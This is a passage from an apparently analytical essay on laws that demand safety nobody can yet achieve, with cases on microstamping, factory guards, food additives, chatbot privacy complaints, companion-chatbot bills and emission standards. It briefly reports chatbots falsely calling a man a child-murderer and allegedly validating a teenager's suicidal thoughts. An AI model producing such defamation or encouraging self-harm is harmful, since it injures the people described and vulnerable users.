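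Debts are a better example for Wilmot-Smith. People who cannot pay still owe the money, and he argues that guarantees and bankruptcy would make no sense if inability cancelled the debt. Kahn answers with the example of Miyu, who owes $300 on Sunday and is robbed on the way to pay it. He thinks the original obligation lapses and a new one, perhaps to pay later with interest, replaces it. On his view, bankruptcy is the court's recognition that the debts have already lapsed. Wilmot-Smith's account is more natural here, because creditors in a bankruptcy share what is left according to how much each is owed, and it is difficult to see how they could do so if the debts had disappeared.

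Wilmot-Smith also concludes that philosophers should give up "ought implies can" in morality, because a legal duty is defensible only if people have a matching moral duty. Kahn would rather give up the claim that legal duties need matching moral ones. This seems the better choice, because a state may have good administrative reasons for holding everyone to one standard of care, even if a few people who fall short have done nothing morally wrong.

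Even if Wilmot-Smith is right about everything else, his argument does little to justify requiring safety that nobody can achieve. The standard of the ordinary driver is convenient because millions of drivers meet it, and most debtors do pay. These examples may justify holding a few people to a standard that most others can meet, but a rule that no drone may ever fall would, like the Roman example of the hippocentaur, require something that nobody can provide.

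### Reasons to do what nobody can do yet

Something that is impossible now may become possible later. Gardner argues that a person can have a reason to do something they are unable to do. His example is a wheelchair user who cannot get through the door of a bus. It would be pointless for her to try to board, but she has good reason to campaign for wider doors. Gardner thinks the simplest explanation is that she already has a reason to travel by bus. If her inability removed that reason, it would be unclear why she should want the bus changed.

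Gardner does accept that people have no reason to do what no conceivable human being could do, such as leap over the stars. But he thinks they may have a reason to run a four-minute mile even if they personally never will. He also observes that someone who offers inability as an excuse has already accepted that they ought to have done the thing, since otherwise there would be nothing to excuse.

Gardner's argument fits unsolved safety problems rather well. If engineers might one day learn to keep drones in the air, a drone firm already has a reason to make its drones safe, and that gives it a reason to pay for research, even though it cannot yet succeed. If no engineer could ever prevent every fall, the firm has a reason to aim only for something close to perfection. However, Gardner's paper is about reasons, and he deliberately leaves duties for another occasion. A person can have a reason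 to do something without having a duty to do it, let alone a duty that a court should enforce. His argument supports a legal duty to work towards safety more directly than a duty to have achieved it.

### Car owners without licence tags

In *Boyd v. Coleman* (1927), the Mississippi Supreme Court considered a duty that car owners could not perform because the state had not supplied the licence tags. Every owner had to pay a yearly tax in December and collect a tag and a certificate. Anyone who paid late owed double, and driving without a tag was a crime. The manufacturer did not deliver the tags in December 1926. About 1,200 reached Alcorn County, which had some 2,500 cars, on or around 6 January.

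W. E. Boyd applied for his tag on 21 January and offered to pay the penalty. When the sheriff refused the payment, Boyd asked the courts to order him to accept it, arguing that all the owners had incurred the penalty and that the state was losing revenue. The court sided with the sheriff, holding that a statute should not be read as requiring a person to do something that has become impossible through causes "for which he is in no way responsible", and that owners should have a reasonable time to pay once the tags arrived.

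Owners could have obeyed the driving law by leaving their cars at home. The court did not think the legislature could have wanted this, since hundreds of thousands of vehicles would have had to "stand unused". It relied on *State v. Gish*, an Iowa case in which the court excused a car owner from prosecution for not displaying plates the state had never supplied.

But the penalty in Boyd's case was for failing to pay in December, and leaving the car at home would not have avoided it. Two years later, in *Havens v. McDaris* (1929), the same court ruled against a woman who had put her car in storage in December and left for Central America. She came back early, applied for a licence in January and objected to the penalty, but the court held that the tax fell on everyone who owned a car in December, whether or not they drove it. The Mississippi court had therefore said more about unused cars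 than it needed to decide Boyd's case, and the Iowa case is the clearer example of a court excusing people who could have stayed off the road.

Both cases were easier than a dispute about unachieved safety would be. The state had caused the problem, the delay was short, and a missing tag did not make a car more dangerous. No legislator had foreseen the shortage, so the judges could reasonably suppose that the legislature would have wanted an exception.

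### The microstamping case

The California legislature understood much better what it was demanding when it required microstamping in 2007. Microstamping means engraving tiny characters inside a pistol so that each shot prints them on the cartridge case, which police could then use to trace the gun. The legislature amended the state's Unsafe Handgun Act, which bars the sale of pistols not on an official roster, so that new models of semiautomatic pistol would count as unsafe unless they printed the characters from at least two places. Selling an unsafe handgun could bring up to a year in jail. The rule was to apply from 2010, but only once the state's Department of Justice had certified that patents did not restrict the technology, which it did in May 2013.

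Gun makers objected that they could not comply. Pew Pew Tactical, a gun website, quotes the head of the manufacturer Ruger as saying that there was "no workable microstamping technology today". A trade association, the National Shooting Sports Foundation, sued, asking the courts to declare the rule unenforceable because nobody could obey it. It relied on the sentence in the 1872 Civil Code and did not argue that the rule was unconstitutional.

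The Court of Appeal agreed that the association could try to prove this. The court thought it would be "illogical to uphold a requirement that is currently impossible to accomplish", according to *California Supreme Court Rejects Ploy to Limit the Legislature's Authority*, an article on the environmental law blog Legal Planet. The article argues that legislatures often set standards beyond existing technology to improve it, and that this ruling would have stopped them from doing so.

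In *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. State of California* (2018), the state's Supreme Court reversed the decision. No court had yet heard evidence, so the Supreme Court had to assume that microstamping from two places was impossible, as the association claimed, but it still upheld the rule. The Civil Code describes its maxims as aids to the just application of the law, and the court concluded that this one helps judges interpret a statute but cannot void it.

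The court accepted that impossibility sometimes excuses noncompliance with a statute. In 1931 it had excused an irrigation district from a drainage requirement because the work would have ruined the district financially. It explained that in such cases judges are working out what the legislature meant, and that legislatures usually do not mean to ruin anyone. Nothing in the text or purpose of the handgun law suggested an exception for impossibility once the rule had taken effect.

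Justice Chin agreed that the maxim could not void the statute. He wrote separately because he thought the majority had gone too far in saying that courts could not make exceptions for impossibility after the Department of Justice had issued its certificate. Chin pointed out that the certificate dealt only with patents, as the state's own lawyer had admitted, so no official had ever decided whether compliance was possible. He thought a court should remain free to excuse someone in particular circumstances that the legislature had not considered. Chin was surely right about the certificate, but his exception would not have helped the association much, because the association claimed that compliance was impossible for every manufacturer.

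The California Supreme Court left open whether the association could instead have succeeded by challenging the department's certificate or by arguing that an impossible requirement violated a constitutional right. A federal court in Tennessee had struck down a statute in 1940 after finding compliance impossible, but that was a constitutional case.

This is nearly the reverse of the Roman rule, which released people from promises that nobody could keep but held them to promises that only they were unable to keep. In California the maxim helps most when someone is caught in unusual circumstances that the legislature overlooked, and least when a whole industry cannot comply, because the legislature probably knew about the difficulty and passed the law anyway.

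### What happened to microstamping after 2018

Manufacturers could keep selling the pistols already on the roster, and largely stopped adding new ones. Industry figures reported in CAT Outdoors' *A Sharpening Stone Defeats the Tech California Wants on Every New Pistol* suggest that the roster shrank by about half while California enforced the rule. In 2020 the legislature reduced the microstamping requirement from two places to one, according to Bearing Arms' *California Attorney General Declares Microstamping Is Viable* (2025), but also required three older models to be removed from the roster for every new one added.

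A constitutional challenge eventually succeeded, but on different grounds. In March 2023 a federal district court in *Boland v. Bonta* temporarily stopped California from enforcing the requirement because the requirement probably violated the right to bear arms.

That September California replaced the rule. The California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping* explains that dealers will have to sell microstamping pistols from 1 January 2028, but only if the department first finds that the technology is viable and that parts or finished pistols are commercially available. The department found the technology viable in July 2025, since an engraved firing pin can print its characters on spent cartridge cases. It has to decide on commercial availability by 1 July 2027. In the meantime it must set performance standards, license companies that make the parts, and fund at least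 one of them to supply parts at a reasonable cost. The mandate would cover only pistols made or delivered to dealers from 2028 onwards.

On 12 August 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, sent Congress a sceptical review of the evidence on microstamping, though it had done no research of its own on the technology. CAT Outdoors, a gun-trade site, reports that the review found "significant disagreement regarding the viability of this technology". Some studies had found readable codes after as many as 2,500 shots, but the results varied with the gun and the ammunition. Nobody had run a large independent blind trial, so there was no reliable estimate of how often examiners would misread a code in practice. Longer extracts appear in NRA-ILA's *Commerce Dept. Explains Why Unconstitutional Microstamping is Also Ineffective* (2026),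 from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, which opposes the law. According to these extracts, an owner could remove the code with a sharpening stone or a small file, or replace the firing pin.

These findings conflict less than they seem to from the headlines. California examined whether an engraved pin can mark a cartridge case, while NIST examined whether the marks are reliable and whether people can defeat them. A manufacturer might be able to fit a pin that is of little use to the police. The 2025 finding also does not show that the gun makers were wrong in 2018, because the rule they were fighting required marks from two places.

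The 2023 law gives manufacturers much of the protection that the court refused to find in the old one, because their duty now applies only if the department finds that the technology works and that somebody sells it. Much therefore depends on how strict a standard the department uses. If it decides in 2027 that neither the parts nor the pistols are available, the mandate will not take effect.

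## The view that a dangerous activity must be done safely or not at all

Anyone can comply with a rule of the form "if you do this, do it safely" by not doing the activity. Gun makers in California, for example, could avoid the microstamping rule by not introducing new models. Supporters of such rules therefore say that they require nothing impossible, even when nobody knows how to do the activity safely. Calls to prohibit superintelligence until developers can build it safely rest on the same idea.

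### The logic of staying out

The argument depends on where the word "required" goes. In the example of the parcel drones, let A stand for "the firm flies drones over the town" and S for "no drone falls", and write O(...) for "it is required that ...". A legislature that wants safe drones could mean either of these rules:

- **O(if A then S).** It is required that, if the firm flies, no drone falls.
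- **If A, then O(S).** If the firm flies, it is required that no drone falls.

They are easy to confuse because a firm breaks both in the same circumstances.

| What the firm does | O(if A then S) | If A, then O(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on the ground | Obeys the rule | Has no duty |
| Flies, and no drone falls | Obeys the rule | Has a duty and meets it |
| Flies, and a drone falls | Breaks the rule | Has a duty and breaks it |

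The first rule is consistent with "ought implies can", but the second is not. According to this principle, a firm has a duty O(p) only if it can make p true. In the first rule, p is the whole statement "if A then S", which the firm can make true by not flying, even though nobody can achieve S. The second rule gives a firm that flies a separate duty, O(S), which it cannot fulfill.

On the first reading, the court punishes the firm for choosing to fly when it could not fly safely, whereas on the second, it punishes the firm for a fall it could not prevent.

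If S is out of reach, the firm can obey the first rule, O(if A then S), only by not flying, so the rule amounts to a ban, O(not A). If another law obliges the firm to fly, it cannot obey both. In standard deontic logic, the logic of duties, O(A) and O(if A then S) together imply O(S), so the firm again has a duty it cannot meet.

Philosophers have long found conditional duties awkward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* credits the Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally with the first attempt to treat conditional and unconditional duties in one system. One lasting difficulty is what duties apply to people who break a rule. In an example James Forrester published in 1984, Smith should not kill Jones, but if he does, he should do it gently. Similarly, a legislature that bans unsafe drones may still want a firm that defies the ban to fit parachutes, and would need a second rule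 to require them.

### Saws and grindstones

British courts enforced "safely or not at all" against factory owners for much of the twentieth century. The Factory and Workshop Act 1901 required employers to fence every dangerous part of a machine securely, regardless of cost, unless its position or construction already made it as safe as a fence would.

In *Davies v Thomas Owen* (1919), some logs were too large for a circular saw to cut with its guards on. The employer removed the guards with the workers' consent, and an injury followed. The jury found that it was not commercially practicable to fence the saw securely, but the court held that the duty to fence it was absolute and made the employer pay. This account comes from a 1963 British parliamentary debate in Hansard, in which the Labour peer Lord Shepherd argued for restoring the old level of protection. The ruling presumably prevented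 the employer only from cutting the larger logs on the saw, since it could still cut smaller ones with the guards on.

A grindstone posed a harder problem, because a worker has to touch the stone with the metal. The Court of Appeal described one accident in *John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost* (1954). In 1951, Mr Frost, a fitter with 25 years' experience, was grinding a piece of metal about four inches long at a steelworks near Chester. The stone turned about 1,450 times a minute. A hood covered its top and back, and a rest stood below, leaving six or seven inches exposed. The metal flicked forward and caught his thumb against the stone.

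The trial judge decided that the grindstone was securely fenced, since covering it completely would have made it "no use as a machine". Two of the three appeal judges disagreed. The third, Lord Justice Somervell, objected that "Parliament cannot have intended to prohibit the use of rotating grindstones". He thought that if Parliament had wanted to ban them, it would hardly have done so by telling employers to keep the machine and fence it permanently.

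According to LawTeacher's *John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost* (2018), the company argued in the House of Lords that it had to fence the stone only as far as it could while still using it. The Lords rejected this and also found that Mr Frost had not been careless. A case note, *John Summers and Sons Ltd v Frost*, adds Lord Reid's remark that an employer must allow for workers' possible lapses. The company could have stopped using the stone, so Somervell's objection, though reasonable about what legislators had in mind, does not show that the duty was impossible to meet.

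Judges had earlier been less strict about power presses. Lord Denning said in the 1963 debate that a fixed guard on a power press would have kept the operator from putting the metal in. The courts had refused to read the law as stopping such machines from working, and accepted a guard that closed automatically just before the press came down. Parliament wrote this solution into the Factories Act 1937. It gave up very little safety because the automatic guard still kept the worker's hands out, but nobody had an equivalent for the grindstone.

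Employers kept grinding after 1955. Oldridge (1971), in *know the law*, a column for vehicle operators, assumed that even the smallest repair workshop would have some form of grinder. The ruling therefore seems to have worked more as a rule about who paid for injuries than as a ban. Lord Reid had complained in 1963 that lawyers tended to see the Factories Act this way, although its main purpose was to prevent accidents.

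The government eventually relaxed the rule, using powers Parliament had given it. Under the Abrasive Wheels Regulations 1970, which took effect in April 1971, a guard had to enclose the whole wheel except the part exposed for the work, but no guard was needed where the work made one impracticable. In return, employers had to meet requirements they could fulfil, such as training the people who mounted the wheels, controlling the speed, and setting the rest as close to the wheel as practicable. The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 replaced the general fencing duty with one that requires guards to the extent practicable.

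### Additives that cause cancer

The Delaney clause is probably the best-known American rule of this kind. Since 1958, companies have needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for new food additives, and the clause prevents the FDA from treating an additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. Congress added a similar clause for colourings in 1960. Both clauses require companies to leave out a cancer-causing substance, not to find a way to make it harmless.

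The Delaney Clause bans color additives found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. In 1986 the FDA approved two cosmetic dyes after estimating that the lifetime cancer risk was at most one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19. A federal appeals court overturned the approvals the next year in *Public Citizen v. Young*. It accepted that the risks were trivial but held that Congress had allowed no exception for them.

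Congress has relaxed the rule when people badly wanted the product. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin, which had caused bladder tumours in rats. It was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and many people with diabetes relied on it. Congress suspended the ban within months and required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded that the tumours arose through a mechanism specific to rats, and Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000. In 1992 a court applied the rule strictly to pesticide residues in processed food, and in 1996 Congress replaced it for pesticides with a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm.

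In 1990 the FDA barred the dye Red No. 3 from cosmetics, but not from food, because high doses had caused thyroid tumours in male rats. Campaign groups petitioned for a ban in 2022, and in January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval for food and oral medicines. Food manufacturers have until January 2027 to comply. The FDA said that the tumours came from a hormonal mechanism in rats and that the evidence did not show a danger to people from the dye in food, but the Delaney Clause still required it to withdraw approval.

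The clause can be strict about a red dye without doing much harm, because confectioners can use another colouring, though in this case it probably did little good either. The 35-year gap between the two bans on Red No. 3 also suggests that the strictness of an absolute rule depends in practice on the officials who apply it.

### Nuclear plants with nowhere to put the waste

In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated technology for permanently disposing of high-level waste. Legislators passed the law partly to head off a stricter proposal on that year's ballot, which voters then rejected. Two electricity companies challenged the law, arguing that only the federal government may regulate the radiation hazards of nuclear power.

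The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. It agreed with the companies that a state could not use concern about radiation as a reason to ban nuclear plants. But states could still decide whether power plants made economic sense, and the court accepted California's explanation that its purpose was economic. If the waste had nowhere to go, storage pools might fill up, reactors might have to close, and customers would bear unpredictable costs. Two justices wrote separately that a state should also be free to refuse nuclear plants on safety grounds.

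The case is weaker support for "safely or not at all" than it first appears. The court upheld the condition as a way to avoid a bad investment and did not rule on whether a government may demand safety that nobody can yet provide.

In 1978 the energy commission found that no approved disposal technology existed, and it repeated the finding in 2005. The federal government chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a permanent site, but stopped funding the project around 2010. California's condition was unusual because an electricity company could not meet it through its own research, since any disposal method would also have needed federal approval. It is hard to know how many plants the law prevented, because companies all over the United States stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s.

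### Chatbots that cannot be accurate about people

The European privacy group noyb has applied the argument to chatbots. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. In April 2024 noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI, which developed the chatbot, replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could filter answers about the person only by blocking other information about them too.

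noyb argued that a system that cannot produce accurate statements about individuals may not lawfully be used to make them. On this view, OpenAI does not have to invent a chatbot that never errs. Until it has one, it must keep ChatGPT from describing people.

A second complaint, made to Norway's authority in March 2025, concerned a worse error. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, it falsely said he had been convicted of murdering two of his children. The story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children.

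OpenAI's best reply is probably that the GDPR requires it to take every reasonable step, which looks more like a duty of care than a duty of result. However, a task force of European data protection authorities wrote in May 2024 that companies could not use technical impossibility to justify breaking the regulation. It also thought that warning users about errors was helpful but did not satisfy the accuracy requirement.

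The complaints had not produced a ruling by March 2025. The Austrian authority had passed the first to its Irish counterpart, which had been formally handling it since September 2024. By the time of the second complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called Mr Holmen a murderer, though noyb objected that the false information might remain in the model.

A developer can abstain from producing certain outputs without withdrawing the whole product. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would not produce certain names. One belonged to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had complained that ChatGPT falsely described him as guilty in a bribery scandal. Blocking names one at a time protects people who complain, but not those who never find out what a chatbot has said about them.

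### The objection that the rule is a ban under another name

Critics often reply that a condition nobody can meet is a ban, and that legislators should have to defend it as one. California had this argument in 2025 over a bill on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing human relationship with the user. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have stopped companies from offering such a chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour. This included encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, engaging in sexually explicit conversation, and putting agreement with the child ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety.

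The bill followed several deaths. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, killed himself after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot. The parents of Adam Raine, aged 16, alleged in a lawsuit that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and advised him on methods.

A coalition of opponents led by a technology trade association said it was unclear how a general-purpose model could comply without shutting out everyone under 18. A chatbot might give ordinary weight-loss advice to a teenager with an eating disorder it could not detect. The coalition also thought that a chatbot should sometimes take a child's beliefs into account, for instance when a seven-year-old asks about Santa.

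Loesel (2025), an analyst at a free-market think tank, argued in *California's Chatbot Law is a Technical Fantasy* that language models work with probabilities and that a determined user can almost always find a way to get a forbidden answer. Loesel expected companies to withdraw from California rather than risk lawsuits and fines of $25,000 per violation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, saying it might unintentionally lead to "a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He argued that young people have to learn to use AI safely and cannot if the law keeps them away from it. The bill's sponsor, in Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), blamed industry pressure and described the bill as a set of basic safety requirements for companies to meet before offering the products to minors.

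The critics were right that a test based on whether a chatbot could foreseeably encourage self-harm was hard to meet. A chatbot that does so once in ten million conversations is still capable of it, and because it is well known that language models sometimes misbehave, a company would struggle to call the failure unforeseeable. A limit on how often a chatbot may fail would have been easier to meet.

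But the critics probably exaggerated how much the bill would have banned. It covered only chatbots that did all three of these things: remembered the user's information and preferences, asked unprompted questions about feelings, and kept up a conversation about personal matters. A company could arguably have offered teenagers a version without one of these features. Switching off memory for a teenager's account does not obviously require a new model, although the opponents denied that the companion features could be separated from the underlying model.

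Supporters of such rules can also accept the word "ban". They could say that medicines are ordinarily kept off the market until they are safe, and that a conditional ban has an advantage over a plain one because it ends when somebody meets the condition. They would still have to show that the harm prevented outweighs what people lose in the meantime. Newsom's point about learning and the deaths are both relevant to that question.

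Some companies choose to avoid a dangerous activity. By March 2026, Character.AI, which made the chatbot in the Setzer case, was barring minors from its chatbots, according to a photo caption in Bay City News' *Bay Area Legislators Introduce Bill to Protect Children From AI Companion Chatbots* (2026).

### What California passed instead

After the veto, Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) noted that it was unclear what would satisfy Governor Newsom. The successor bill, SB 1119, passed the state Senate 39 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Business groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, though their coalition letter, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), called it an important step in the right direction. Newsom signed the bill on 10 September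 2026.

A new California law limits how long minors may talk to chatbots and requires safety plans and built-in mental health resources (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the parents and may be liable for failing to act. Operators can meet these duties with existing methods, although chatbots will presumably miss some threats.

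*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that under the law, operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. A company that cannot reliably tell a teenager from an adult can therefore comply by treating all its users as teenagers, which is much cheaper than leaving the market.

Newsom signed AB 1709 the same day. It requires social media companies either to stop offering "addictive" tools such as infinite scroll to users under 16 or to keep those users off their platforms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged him to veto it, arguing that the definition was so broad that the law would effectively ban social media for this age group. Newsom himself objected to AB 1064 on similar grounds. One difference is that companies already know how to switch off infinite scroll, but nobody knows how to make a chatbot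 incapable of giving bad advice.

### People who cannot stay out

The argument that anyone who cannot act safely should abstain works only for those who are free to abstain. Suppose one law requires a water company to supply a city, and another forbids it to supply water containing any trace of a chemical that no filter can fully remove. The company then has no lawful option. Nuclear waste creates a similar difficulty. California could refuse new reactors, but its existing ones had already produced spent fuel, which somebody had to store whether or not a permanent storage method existed.

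The usual reply in these cases is to change one of the two duties. The legislature can let the water company stop supplying water, or require it to remove only as much of the chemical as it can. Lord Shepherd made a similar proposal for factory machinery in 1963. He wanted an absolute duty to fence, with a minister able to grant exemptions where compliance was impracticable. An employer would then have to ask for an exemption before using the machine, rather than plead impossibility after an accident.

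Some people can stop a dangerous activity only at great expense. In *Latimer v AEC* (1953), a worker was hurt when he slipped on a factory floor after a flood. The trial judge awarded him £550 for negligence, but the House of Lords ruled for the employer, which had spread sawdust as far as its supplies went. The Lords did not think a reasonable employer would have closed the works over that degree of danger. Under a duty of care, stopping is therefore one possible precaution, and a court decides whether the risk was serious enough to require it. Under a strict rule, the court does not weigh the risk, which makes sense only if the legislature has already decided that the activity is not worth the danger.

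A company that would lose money by stopping a dangerous activity can still stop, however, and the people exposed to the danger often have even less choice than the company does. For example, a company can decide whether its chatbot describes private individuals, who may never have heard of the chatbot.

### People who turn to something worse

A ban can also increase danger if people replace the banned product with a worse one. The Delaney clause had this effect with pesticides, according to a 1987 report from the US National Research Council. Regulators refused new pesticides that carried a slight cancer risk, while farmers kept using older, more dangerous ones approved under looser standards. Similarly, a state that refuses nuclear plants may burn more gas.

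Loesel similarly expected teenagers who were shut out of mainstream chatbots to move to obscure services with few safeguards. He cited a study of Louisiana, which found that after the state began requiring age checks for pornographic websites, visitors moved from large sites that complied to smaller ones that did not, or used software that hid their location.

Some teenagers probably would move to obscure chatbots. But the study measured where people went, not whether they came to more harm, and a teenager might use an obscure chatbot much less than one already built into a familiar app. Loesel also assumed that the mainstream services were safer, but Common Sense Media and its allies said that in their tests, chatbots from Meta and Character.AI easily produced sexual content and dangerous advice. If that is right, moving to an obscure service might not make much difference.

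Legislators can reduce the problem by applying the same standard to the substitutes. Congress could have reviewed older pesticides as strictly as new ones, although farmers would then have had fewer to choose from. Applying the same standard is harder when the substitute is outside the legislature's jurisdiction, as a foreign website may be. A strict rule could then leave people worse off even though every company it binds can obey it.

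## The view that law should demand safety in order to bring it about

Supporters of this view admit that industry cannot meet the standard on the day the law passes, but they argue that it never will unless the law first requires it to. A legislature can ban some activities until somebody finds a way to make them safe, but this is harder when people depend on the activity, as they do on driving to work. In 1970 exhaust fumes were filling American cities with smog, and no manufacturer sold a clean car. Congress was not going to ban driving, so it ordered manufacturers to build clean cars within about five years.

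### How a technology-forcing rule works

The dated standard in the drone example is a technology-forcing rule. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) defines such rules rather narrowly. A regulator sets a limit and a date, and manufacturers choose the technology, which has already worked in an experiment or a pilot but is not yet in widespread commercial use. Under this definition, the rule forces manufacturers to turn a prototype into a product. Forcing them to invent something that has no prototype is more ambitious, and the best-known success of technology forcing, the catalytic converter, is not an example of that.

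A deadline has little effect without a penalty, which for a manufacturer is usually exclusion from the market. But legislators may have misjudged what engineers can do, so somebody also needs the power to grant a delay. The possibility of a delay weakens the incentive that the penalty creates. Suppose a research programme would cost a drone firm $100 million and has an even chance of success, and exclusion from the market would cost the firm $1 billion. If the firm is certain that the government will enforce the deadline, the research is worth $500 million to it on average, five times its cost. If the firm thinks there is only a one in ten chance of enforcement, the research is worth $50 million, and the firm would do better to spend its money on lobbying for a delay.

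The chance of enforcement also depends on what other firms do. A government can shut out one manufacturer that has fallen behind, but it is unlikely to close a whole industry, so firms that all fail together are fairly safe from enforcement.

Officials rarely know which invention will work, so it helps to let manufacturers choose how to meet a standard. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, add that a firm told to install a particular device has little reason to look for a better one. Sometimes, though, only one known device can meet the standard, and a rule about results is then in practice an order to fit that device.

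### Why firms may neglect a solution

Cleaner exhaust mostly benefits people other than the car's buyer, so a manufacturer that pays for it gets little back. A law that requires only what is already available can weaken the manufacturer's incentive further. In the 1950s Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, wanted to require emission controls on cars sold in the county. According to the National Research Council, the county's lawyers advised that any such requirement would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void" until someone had perfected and marketed a device. Carmakers could therefore postpone the requirement by not perfecting a device themselves.

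California got round the problem by looking beyond the carmakers. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a report for the US Department of Transportation, describes how a 1963 law allowed the state to require exhaust controls on new cars within a year of certifying that practical and reasonably priced systems existed. In March 1964 the carmakers said they could not fit any before the 1967 model year. In June the state certified four devices, three of them catalytic converters from outside suppliers. In August the carmakers announced they would, after all, have their own devices ready for 1966 models.

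The carmakers had evidently understated or underestimated how soon they could meet the California standard, by at least a year. They met it by adjusting carburettors and spark timing, and some added an air pump, so their compliance does not prove that they were hiding a converter.

The US Justice Department made a more serious accusation in 1969, when it sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls. The environmental law professor Ann Carlson notes in Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* that the case ended in a settlement, so the allegation never went to trial. The settlement barred the carmakers from sharing research on emissions, which, according to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*, left nobody knowing how far the technology had advanced.

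### The 1970 Clean Air Act

Earlier federal exhaust limits had required only what was feasible at the time. The results disappointed the health secretary, who told Congress in 1967 that the technology had "tended to meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand". The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court, quoted the remark in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a ruling on the law that Congress passed next.

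The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxide by 1976. Senator Edmund Muskie, their chief sponsor, argued that Congress should first establish what public health required. He accepted that industries might "be asked to do what seems to be impossible at the present time".

Muskie was asking for something physically possible. In the 1950s the engineer Eugene Houdry had built a rudimentary catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. But leaded petrol ruined it, and nobody had tested it in extreme heat or cold. Ford warned Congress in 1970 that, with the technology it knew of, it would have to stop producing cars after 1 January 1975.

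Congress provided one way out. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could postpone each deadline by a year, but only if it found that all of the following were true:

- The delay was essential to the public interest or to public health.
- The manufacturer had made every effort in good faith.
- The manufacturer had shown that the technology was not available in time.
- A continuing study by the National Academy of Sciences, and any other information the EPA had, did not indicate otherwise.

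Any longer delay needed another Act of Congress.

By April 1972, Ford, General Motors, Chrysler, International Harvester and Volvo had applied for an extra year to meet the 1975 emission limits. At the EPA's hearings, the catalyst maker Engelhard said its converter had met the limits for 25,000 miles and would probably last the required 50,000. Ford, which was developing the converter with Engelhard, replied that the test had used lead-free petrol and a special oil that drivers would not be able to buy. Engelhard officials later said Chrysler had dropped the company as a supplier because it had contradicted Chrysler in public. Chrysler said it had switched for economic reasons.

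Vinsel argues that the EPA's hearings and assessments established the state of the art, which the ban on sharing research had obscured. A procedure for granting delays can therefore also help the government find out what is technically possible, provided that suppliers and rivals can give evidence as well as the firms asking for more time.

### What if the regulator guesses wrong?

William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused the delay in May 1972, and four of the manufacturers went to court. His evidence was thin. Carmakers and suppliers had data on 500 test cars, but only one had met the 1975 limits, and nobody had driven any of them for 50,000 miles. Ruckelshaus had predicted how the cars would perform. For each one, he took its emissions at 4,000 miles, multiplied them by a factor for wear, then adjusted the result for things such as lead in the fuel and the difference between a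 prototype and a mass-produced car. None of GM's cars had the most promising type of converter, so he estimated how they would perform with one that other carmakers, mainly Ford, had tested.

The D.C. Circuit rejected the companies' argument that technology was "available" only if it existed when they applied. It allowed the EPA to make reasonable predictions, since engineers could keep improving a design until production began. But the court also considered the consequences of a mistake. An EPA official had argued that if the agency wrongly refused a delay, it could relax the standard later, but it could not take back a delay that companies had relied on.

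The court thought late relief would be unfair to whichever company had done most to comply. Ford appeared to be ahead of GM. If GM failed to meet the limits, the government would probably relax them for everyone, and Ford would have tooled up to make cars that were cleaner than the law required but drove worse than its rivals'. A company that expects such relief has little reason to comply before its rivals.

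The court also thought an extra year would do little damage. It relied on the National Academy's estimate that cars built to the 1974 rules would already emit 80% less hydrocarbon and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled ones. If the 1975 models were expensive and drove badly, people might keep their old cars longer, and pollution might rise. The court sent the case back to the EPA, which had not shown that its predictions were reliable enough.

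### How catalytic converters spread

In April 1973 the EPA granted the extra year, but it set interim limits strict enough to encourage carmakers to use converters. It also let California impose tougher limits from the 1975 model year. Ruckelshaus reasoned that this would maintain momentum while limiting the risks of introducing a new technology everywhere at once.

Ford and Chrysler then asked Congress to freeze the limits at the 1974 level, but other companies weakened their case. The EPA had certified in December 1972 that a new Honda engine met the original 1975 limits without a converter, and both Ford and Chrysler had licences to make it. GM, which had invested heavily in converters, told Congress that they were ready and would save enough fuel to cover their price of $150.

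No new American car had a catalytic converter in the 1974 model year. In 1975, 80.7% had an oxidising converter, which reduces hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions, according to National Research Council figures. GM put one on every car, Chrysler on about 75% and Ford on about 70%. The EPA helped by ordering petrol stations to offer unleaded fuel.

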